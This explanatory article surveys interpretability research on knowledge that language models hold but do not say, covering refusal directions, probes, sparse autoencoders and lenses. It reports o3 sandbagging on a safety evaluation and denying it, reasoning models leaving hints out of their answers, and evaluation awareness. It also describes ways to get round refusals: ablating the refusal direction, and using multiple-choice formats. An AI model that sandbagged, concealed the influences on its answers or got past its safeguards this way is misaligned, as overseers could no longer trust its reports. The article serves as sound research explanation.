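# Finding and changing what a language model will not say: interpretability methods for suppressed behaviour and knowledge

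## What does it mean for a model to hold something it will not say?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a huge body of text, to continue text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of the information inside a model affects its behaviour but stays out of its answers, sometimes because developers trained the model to withhold it and sometimes for reasons nobody planned. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, gives researchers ways to look for this information and, in some cases, to change its effect on the model's behaviour.

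In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on answers that all suited a user of one gender, and also trained it to deny knowing that gender. When a user asks directly what their gender is, the model replies that it has no information. Yet on questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender, it scores about as well as an ordinary copy of Gemma with the gender written into the prompt. The fact is suppressed, in that it is present in the model and can affect its behaviour but is kept out of its normal output.

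### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately and seems to do much of the factual recall.

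Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

vector after a layer = vector before it + attention update + MLP update

This running sum is called the residual stream, and the list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation. Because each component adds its output to the sum, researchers can ask how much a single component contributed, and they can add or subtract a vector of their own.

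After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the scores are then converted into probabilities. The program picks either the likeliest token or a random one weighted by probability, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reader sees only the tokens that the program picked. This design allows the residual stream to hold information that does not show up in the token scores.

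Models acquire most of their knowledge in pre-training, when they learn to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Post-training then teaches them to behave as assistants, which includes refusing some requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training. They ran a model on a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France"), copied its activations one at a time into a run on a false one ("The city of Seattle is in France"), and recorded which copies pushed the model's output towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps of which activations mattered correlated at 0.98 or higher between the two versions on all seven datasets. The internal pattern that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, while the pattern linked to refusal changed. The tests used only simple statements about things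 like cities, number sizes and translations, but the result fits the idea that post-training mostly changes which knowledge a model expresses and leaves the stored knowledge in place.

### Five reasons for a missing answer

The clearest case is an open refusal, because the user can see that something is missing. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models with downloadable weights, which often decline questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models can also give false or evasive answers, with no sign that anything is missing. When the researchers asked Qwen3-32B how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur cultural traditions, it answered that the Chinese government had always been committed to protecting them.

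A model can also fail to show an ability it has. Schoen and colleagues (2025, cited by Cywiński and colleagues) documented OpenAI's o3 strategically underperforming on a fictional safety evaluation and then denying it. This is usually called sandbagging. Researchers reproduce it by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

Other internal states never appear in the output. A model may register that a prompt looks like a test and adjust its behaviour without saying so. Barez and colleagues list such evaluation awareness among the main weaknesses of judging models by behaviour. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests a smaller and better controlled case, in which the prompt forbids a concept and the model avoids it. The concept is still easier to recover from the activations than when the prompt is unrelated to it. However,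 the signal peaked in roughly the first four layers, which may only mean that a model has to process the forbidden concept to follow the instruction.

A model may also say nothing about a subject because it never learned about it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered to remove material related to biological hazards. The strong filter dropped 8 to 9% of documents. If the filter worked, these models have no knowledge of the subject to suppress. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) uses invented entities as a purer control, since no model can have learned about something nobody ever wrote about.

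Unlearning means training or editing a model to make it lose specific knowledge, but the model may still hold that knowledge afterwards. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning methods, separates those that try to remove the knowledge from those that only stop the model from producing it.

### Reasoning that mentions a hint and answers that do not

Some withholding is visible without special tools, because reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and the two texts can be compared. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key presented as coming from unauthorised access. In 10,506 cases the model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint.

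In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. Neither mentioned it in the remaining 11.8%, though some of these may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint.

The suppression rate, the share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, varied widely. It was 93.0% of 819 cases for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers mentioned a hint. On one question with the illicit answer key, GPT-OSS-120B referred to the key in its reasoning but answered only "B", while DeepSeek-R1's answer cited the unauthorised access as its basis. Although DeepSeek-R1 was more open about hints than GPT-OSS-120B, it still went along with the professor on 328 of 498 questions.

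The 93.0% figure measures omission and does not by itself show concealment, because GPT-OSS-120B often answers with a single letter, which leaves no room to mention anything. Keyword matching also favours the reasoning, which typically runs to thousands of tokens, because the keyword list includes ordinary words like "source" and "pattern" that will appear there by chance more often than in a short answer. A few reasoning traces do contain explicit plans to leave something out. Young hypothesises that the omissions are a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer.

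Reasoning text is also generated by the model, so it can leave out an influence just as an answer can. In the 11.8% of cases where the influence is mentioned nowhere in the text, reading more output will not reveal it.

### Why outputs often cannot tell suppression from absence

A model that hides an answer can produce the same wrong output as a model that never had one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) starts from this problem. Asking the question many times helps less than one would expect in telling the two apart.

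Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much less. They define a model's knowledge of a question by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and scoring each answer:

knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A score of 1 means perfect knowledge. The definition works with any scoring method, so it can be used to compare external scores, which use only the model's word probabilities, with internal scores, which come from a small classifier that reads the model's activations. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, measured knowledge was higher with internal scores in all three models tested, by a relative average of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the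 model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Nobody trained these models to keep record labels secret. Knowledge can stay out of the output because the model is bad at retrieving it, with no suppression by training involved. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) had already pointed the same way: on one set of factual questions Llama 3 8B put the right answer first only 17.2% of the time but had it among its top five candidates 57.9% of the time. (Five guesses are of course easier than one.)

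So repeated wrong answers are weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. Inconsistent answers can be evidence that it is suppressing the knowledge instead. Qwen3 usually produces falsehoods about the Uyghurs but occasionally gives an accurate account with specific facts, which Casademunt and colleagues take as a sign that the knowledge is there. A lucky guess is unlikely to be both detailed and correct. The evidence is stronger when a model uses the fact in another task, as when the Gemma model denies knowing the user's gender but correctly answers questions that depend on it. A third kind of evidence is causal. If researchers change the internal representation of an answer and the model's output changes accordingly, the representation was affecting the output.

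That last test requires access that most users do not have. Black-box methods, such as clever prompts, repeated sampling and prefills, work only with inputs and outputs. In a prefill, the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. White-box methods read or change the model's activations or weights, so they need the model's files or a developer's cooperation.

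### Reading, adding and removing a direction

Most white-box methods treat activations as points in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts. For many concepts, researchers can find a direction, a vector of length one, such that an activation extends further along it when the concept is present. They often compute it by averaging the activations from prompts with the concept and subtracting the average from prompts without it. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict a property from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is also a direction, combined with a threshold.

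Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Take an activation h = (3, 4) and a direction d = (1, 0).

| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read how strongly h points along d | d·h = 1×3 + 0×4 | 3 |
| Steering: add the direction, here with strength 2 | h + 2d | (5, 4) |
| Ablation: remove the direction | h − (d·h)d = (3, 4) − 3×(1, 0) | (0, 4) |

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, so that later layers compute with the changed values. Ablation means removing something to find out what depended on it, and here we remove everything along d. The readout along d is then 0, and the second coordinate is unchanged. If a vector w does not have length one, the removal formula is h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w.

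In a real model, ablating one concept may also weaken others. Many researchers think that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Suppose a second concept in the example lies along (0.6, 0.8). Its readout is 5 before the ablation and 3.2 after it, a drop of more than a third. Also, not every concept has a direction. Barez and colleagues describe the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list several counterexamples.

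### Decodable information and used information

Information is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations. The model uses it if changing it changes what the model does. Decodable information is not necessarily used, because a probe can recover information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on a probe that distinguishes true from false using Gemma 2 9B's activations. They broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Some features mattered both to the probe and to the model's own True/False output. Removing up to 54 of these flipped as many as 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features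 flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%, so the ordering seems more solid than the size of the difference. Activations can also affect a model's output when a probe can barely read the relevant information from them. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of an image model that counts objects, this was true of some middle-layer activations, while final-layer activations showed the reverse.

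Dingeto tested whether a direction from which a model's knowledge can be decoded also affects its answers. Dingeto told eight models to answer multiple-choice questions contrary to what they knew, then read from their activations which option each model recognised as correct. The readout found the right option 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% on questions the models did not know. When Dingeto added the direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B switched to that option in 18.9% of trials, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore uses the direction, but the low switch rate leaves plenty of room for other influences on its answer.

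Negative results are harder to interpret. When a linear probe fails, the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. When an ablation changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. A readout that works well on suppressed answers still cannot distinguish knowledge that unlearning has erased from knowledge the model never had, because it finds nothing in either case.

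## What happens inside a model when it refuses?

Open refusal is the easiest kind of withholding to study because researchers can provoke it at will. They roughly divide the process into three steps. The model's early and middle layers detect features of the request that bear on whether to answer. The middle layers write the result into the residual stream as a signal along a particular direction, and attention spreads that signal across text positions. Later layers read the signal and, if it is strong enough, produce words like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that".

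This outline comes from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of the first step in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The researchers wrote three harmless requests that Gemma answers but comes close to refusing. They calculated which sparse autoencoder features early in the model would most strengthen the refusal signal later on, then turned those features up one at a time. One request asked for a strategy for hugging a person. Its top feature responds to sexual content, and turning it up made Gemma decline to write sexually explicit material. For a question about testing a new bacterium in the lab, turning up a feature for infectious diseases produced a refusal that mentioned a dangerous pathogen.

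The wording of these refusals is weak evidence about their cause, since a model may start refusing before it generates a reason. But Gemma answered all three requests until the researchers changed a feature, so the features can trigger refusal. Three handwritten prompts are not enough to measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar route in Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Features for particular dangers activate more general features for harmful requests, which promote a refusal. The specific features mostly respond to ordinary text, while the general ones typically respond to conversations between a user and an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues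 suggest that pre-training teaches a model about many separate kinds of harm and that later training connects them to refusal. The later training may also strengthen existing connections. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite earlier evidence that models refuse fairly often even before they are trained as assistants.

### Finding the refusal direction

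Researchers find the signal in the second step by difference in means, the averaging and subtracting already described for other concepts. Here they compare activations h from requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers, all taken at the same layer and text position:

r = mean(h on refused prompts) − mean(h on answered prompts)

Averaging cancels out much of what varies from one request to the next and leaves what separates the two groups. Here is an invented example with two-dimensional activations:

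| Prompt | Outcome | Activation | Readout along r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refused | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| B | refused | (7, 4) | 7.4 |
| C | answered | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| D | answered | (4, 1) | 3.2 |

The refused prompts average (6, 5) and the answered ones (3, 1), so r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), which produces the readouts in the last column. Adding r to prompt C moves it to (5, 5) and raises its readout to 7, close to those of the refused prompts. Removing the direction from prompt A reduces its readout to 0.

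So far r only describes a difference between two groups. To learn whether the difference matters, researchers have to intervene.

### The two causal tests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, kept the one that worked best on a small validation set, and tested it on new requests.

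In the removal test, the models received 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which they normally refused. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply and the models gave harmful answers instead. In the addition test, the models received 100 harmless requests, which they normally answer, and adding the vector made them refuse these too. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous. The removal test is evidence that the models need the direction to refuse, and the addition test is evidence that the direction is enough to produce a refusal.

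In a second removal test, on 159 harmful requests, the effect varied widely between models. The share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 9.5% to 84.3% in Qwen 14B, but only from 0% to 22.6% in Llama 2 7B. Llama 2's default instructions contain safety guidelines, and without these instructions the rate after removal was 79.9%. So something other than the removed direction seems to have kept Llama 2 from giving harmful answers.

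The result fails outright in at least one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in text before it answers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports tests of several directions in this model. One, taken from the end of the prompt, turned 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Another removed 88% of refusals, but only by reducing the output to nonsense. A test that only looks for missing apologies would count the nonsense as a success, which is why Arditi and colleagues also had a classifier check whether the new answers were harmful.

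### Judging harm and refusing

The harmful requests in the original comparison were also the refused ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by also including harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. They read activations from Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the reply.

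At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, so harmful requests that the model went on to answer still had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model answered or refused, so the harmful requests it answered were grouped with the harmless ones it answered.

The second pattern could still arise if the model misclassified these requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning that it could and "No" meaning that it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

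The first result is stronger evidence. If the harmfulness direction only pushed the model towards refusing, it should have favoured "No", but it did the opposite. The second result is harder to interpret, because a push towards refusal also favours "No" and could hide a change in the model's judgement.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) also supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. In intact Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, the researchers added a vector for recognising harm. When this changed how a model interpreted a request, it led to a refusal in more than 93% of cases. When they switched off the attention heads that carry out refusals and added the vector again, at up to 20 times its basic strength, refusals did not return. This suggests that recognising harm normally leads to refusal, but the two depend on different parts of the model. The degree of separation varies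 by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions lie close together in the middle layers and diverge most in the late ones.

A model can register harm and answer anyway, because recognising harm is separate from refusing. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found this in several languages with less training data, where a probe could still detect harm but the refusal signal stayed too weak to produce a refusal. Answer format can also matter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that the refusal signal did not build up when hazardous questions were multiple-choice, and that two models almost never refused them, including ones they often refused when open-ended.

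Developers can also use the gap by monitoring the harmfulness signal directly. Zhao and colleagues report that a detector reading Qwen2's own activations caught 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to classify unsafe text.

### Cones of directions

Difference in means produces one vector for each comparison, so it cannot show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by optimisation. They looked for vectors that pass both causal tests while leaving the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every mixture of them also passes:

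cone = all vectors λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive

In two dimensions, a cone is the wedge between two arrows. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Larger cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them had only a weak effect.

A model with a five-dimensional cone may have fewer than five refusal mechanisms, as the invented example shows. Suppose that later layers produce a refusal whenever the readout along (0.6, 0.8) is above 5, so only that direction affects the outcome. Removing (1, 0) from prompt A still lowers its readout from 7.8 to 4.8, and removing (0, 1) lowers it to 3, so either removal ends the refusal. Adding enough of either direction to prompt C causes a refusal. Every direction between them also passes both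 tests.

An intervention works if it changes enough of the information that later layers use. A direction can therefore control refusal without being the whole mechanism or the exact direction that the model uses.

Wollschläger and colleagues have stronger evidence for several mechanisms. They first showed that two directions can be perpendicular without being independent. Because a model's layers are not linear, removing one direction early on can weaken the other in later layers, and in their experiments it did. They then required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer, and several refusal directions met this stricter condition. Each new direction tended to have a weaker effect than those before it, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together affected refusal more than removing the difference-in-means direction.

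This is good evidence that several separate things contribute to refusal, but they could be either separate mechanisms or inputs to one final decision, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the example. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same target answers, and acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Different refusals, one trade-off

Most of this work treats refusal as a response to dangerous requests, but models also refuse for other reasons. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. These included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information, tasks the model cannot perform and harmless requests it wrongly refuses.

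They computed a difference-in-means direction for each category and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for categories such as missing information. This may be why Zhao and colleagues, who compared only different kinds of harm, found refusal directions fairly consistent.

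Despite these differences, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tested them on 200 requests, half of which a model should refuse. They chose the requests so that each unmodified model handled exactly half of each group correctly. Gemma refused everything when they added the hate speech direction. When they added the direction for incomplete questions, it refused 92% of the requests it should refuse and 94% of those it should answer. Two rates near 100% are bound to be similar, but these also rose together at weaker steering strengths. Across all models and directions, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, compared with 50% before steering, so the models refused more often but got hardly any better at choosing what to refuse.

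The directions did produce different styles of refusal. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to replies stressing that the model is not human, while the direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that directions for "I don't know" and "that would be unsafe" affect both how often a model refuses and the reason it gives.

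Part of this seems to happen late, in the third step, where the signal becomes words. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split Gemma 2 9B's refusal direction into components. Removing one component in a late layer replaced first-person refusals such as "I cannot provide instructions" with impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why different refusal directions have similar effects. They found a small core of features that are active across many kinds of refusal, and many others that are specific to a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. When they rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal features, the result usually had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original. This suggests that the 11 directions are different mixtures of features that all include some of the same core.

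The removal results also point to a shared component, though less clearly. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories together ended 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. Removing only the main safety direction ended 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. These low figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same work, where removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals and left 30 to 50% of other refusals in place, so the shared trade-off under steering is the firmer finding.

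### Backup features and bottlenecks

If a model has backup features for refusal, removing one feature may change nothing even though that feature normally contributes to the refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of features whose removal turns a refusal into an answer. They found evidence of redundant features that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed. A researcher who recorded only the features active during a normal refusal would miss these.

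Refusal also appears to be redundant across layers. In an informal replication of the original experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, removal worked just as well when the experimenter skipped the layer with the strongest individual effect. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) measured the contribution of other layers on 64 harmful prompts, using log-odds, a score that is positive when refusal is more likely than not. The average was 4.9 normally, −4.1 after removal at one layer and −12.6 after removal at all layers. Removal at one layer was therefore enough to make the average negative, but the other layers still supplied much of the signal.

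The same researchers then disabled selected connections between components that feed the signal, which lowered the score to −9.7. Disabling random sets of connections barely changed the score. With the selected connections still disabled, they restored only the activation's readout along the refusal direction at a single layer, which is one number at each position in the prompt. The score returned to 4.1, recovering 94.2% of the drop.

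This directly shows that many components can produce a signal that then passes through a narrow channel. The researchers limit their claim to the circuit and score they tested, and do not conclude that all refusal is one-dimensional. Their finding helps explain Arditi and colleagues' result even if refusal itself is not simple.

### When declining is the default

Models also decline because they do not know an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this kind of refusal appears to be the default, and recognising a name turns it off.

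Lindsey and colleagues studied refusal by building a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million features and tracing which features influenced one another on a given prompt. Because the approximation is imperfect, they checked the results by changing features in the original model.

Researchers asked a model which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activated the "can't answer" features, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them further. The model apologised and said it could find no record of him. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

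The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning the same features down on the Jordan question sometimes produced words like "Underspecified". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the circuit. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish come from that quarter.

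The circuit could explain some invented answers, because a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous one he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active and were inhibiting the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, the model declined instead. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), once the default of declining is off, the model produces a plausible answer whether or not it has a true one.

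Other models may not work this way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in each of four models that separates real from invented names, and each was nearly perpendicular to that model's refusal direction. Gemma almost always made up facts about the invented names, while Llama refused to answer. Llama must therefore have some route from recognising an invented name to refusing, but the measured direction did not reveal it.

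Training a model to decline more often only partly stops it from inventing answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), researchers trained models to refuse 1,000 questions that the models had previously answered with inventions. The models learned to decline other questions of the same kind. But when the invented answer drew on something the model associated with the subject, as in the Karpathy case, they declined only 28% of the time.

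## Can an unspoken concept be read from a model's activations?

Unlike a refusal, a concept the model never mentions leaves nothing in the output to study, so researchers have to look for it in the activations. They often find it there, but this rarely proves the model was suppressing it, because a concept can be active and unspoken for ordinary reasons.

Four tools do most of this work: linear probes, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. (Other tools write whole sentences about an activation, at a higher cost and with more risk of made-up content.)

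### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests for one concept that the researcher chooses in advance. The researcher collects texts that involve the concept and similar texts that do not, runs the model on all of them and records an activation h from each. Training then adjusts the weights w and the constant b in this formula until the first group gets high values and the second gets low ones:

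probability that the concept is present = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the activation (2, 1) gives σ(2), or 0.88, and the activation (0, 1) gives σ(−2), or 0.12.

Probes take little compute to train, but they detect only the concepts researchers thought to look for. They also learn any other difference between the two groups of texts. If the texts about bears are all set in the Arctic, a probe trained to detect bears may detect snow instead. Researchers guard against this by adding near misses to the second group, such as snowy scenes without a bear, and by testing the probe on new texts.

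A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and no concept chosen in advance. It learns a dictionary of directions from a large collection of activations, and it works in two steps:

feature strengths: f = ReLU(A·h + a)

rebuilt activation: ĥ = D·f + c

The first step turns the activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, with ReLU replacing every negative number by zero. The second step multiplies each direction in the dictionary D by its strength and adds up the results. Training sets A, a, D and c so as to minimise

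‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises heavy use of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do this.

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of active features, which can include concepts that nobody was looking for or that have no one-word name. This takes more work, because researchers have to collect activations, train a dictionary for a particular place in a particular model, check it and then interpret it (Hugging Face, *J-Space*, 2026). The autoencoder can miss a concept that has no feature of its own, or one that lies in the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Researchers can also overlook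 a concept that the autoencoder did find if its feature is wrongly labelled.

### Reading activations as words

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes an activation from a middle layer and scores it as if it came from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before scoring, W is its usual scoring matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output ranks the whole vocabulary by how likely each token would be to come next if the remaining layers added nothing.

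The logit lens only works if a concept has the same direction in the middle of the model as it does at the end, which is often not the case. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours some tokens over others, and fails entirely on certain models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The Jacobian lens is meant to correct for this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. It adds one matrix, J, for each layer:

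Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(J·h))

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The derivative ∂h_final / ∂h measures how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in h changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each. Within a sample, they averaged the effects on the same position and every later one, so the lens can pick up words the model might say later as well as its next word. Averaging over unrelated texts is meant to keep a direction's general effect and cancel out effects specific to one sentence. Once the average has been computed, reading each activation takes one extra matrix multiplication.

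An older method, the tuned lens, also has a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps in between. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests that this happens because a trained predictor uses everything that usually follows from a concept. He suggests that a derivative avoids this because it measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing.

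### A two-word example

Take a model that knows only the words "sun" and "moon" and has two-dimensional activations. The first number of the final activation is the score for "sun" and the second is the score for "moon". (We leave out norm, which would not change the order here.)

At a middle layer the activation is (3, 1). The remaining layers rotate it by a quarter turn, which sends any activation (x, y) to (−y, x). They do this by adding (−4, 2), so the final activation is (−1, 3) and the model outputs "moon".

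We can find J by slightly increasing each number in the middle activation in turn. Increasing the first number raises the second number in the final activation by the same amount, and increasing the second lowers the first number in the final activation by the same amount. The rows of J are therefore (0, −1) and (1, 0).

| Reader | Vector it scores | Score for "sun" | Score for "moon" | Top word |
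|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h = (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | "sun", 88% |
| Jacobian lens | J·h = (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | "moon", 98% |

J is exact in this example because the later layers transform every activation in the same way. In a real model, their effect depends on the text, so averaging over texts can lose information. If the later layers rotated activations a quarter turn to the left on half the texts and to the right on the other half, the rotations would cancel in the average, so J would be zero and the lens would show nothing.

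### How much better is the Jacobian lens?

Hugging Face compared the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" became visible with the logit lens only after layer 26. *JLence*, an independent reproduction on four open models, used a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, while the logit lens gave noise until layer 31.

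Gurnee and colleagues tested this more systematically in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts that require the model to work out a known intermediate concept without saying it. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the logit lens on all six sets, though its lead was modest on two. Both lenses gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

The two lenses may differ little on answers that a model actually suppresses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) applied both to 25 prompts on which the model Minerva 7B suppressed the right answer. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the Jacobian lens ranked the answer in its top ten for all 25 prompts, and the logit lens did so for 21. The logit lens ranked the other four answers only slightly lower, from 17th to 21st. Of the 25 prompts, 18 used the same kind of framing.

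*J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens recovered the next token better than the Jacobian lens in OpenAI's older GPT-2, at all 11 layers of the small version and 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, since Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at predicting the next token, which is not its purpose. Its worse performance on the five tokens after that is harder to explain. However, GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it. On a similar next-token test, *JLence* also found that the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but not in larger models. The Jacobian lens's advantage may therefore depend on the size or type of the model.

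### Probing for a forbidden white bear

In a 1987 psychology experiment, telling people not to think of a white bear could make them think of it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. The researchers wrote 136 everyday prompts, such as "Describe an arctic environment", and gave the model five versions of each. One version added no instruction, so the concept was absent. The others told the model to include the concept, not to mention it, not to mention something described in other words, or not to mention something unrelated.

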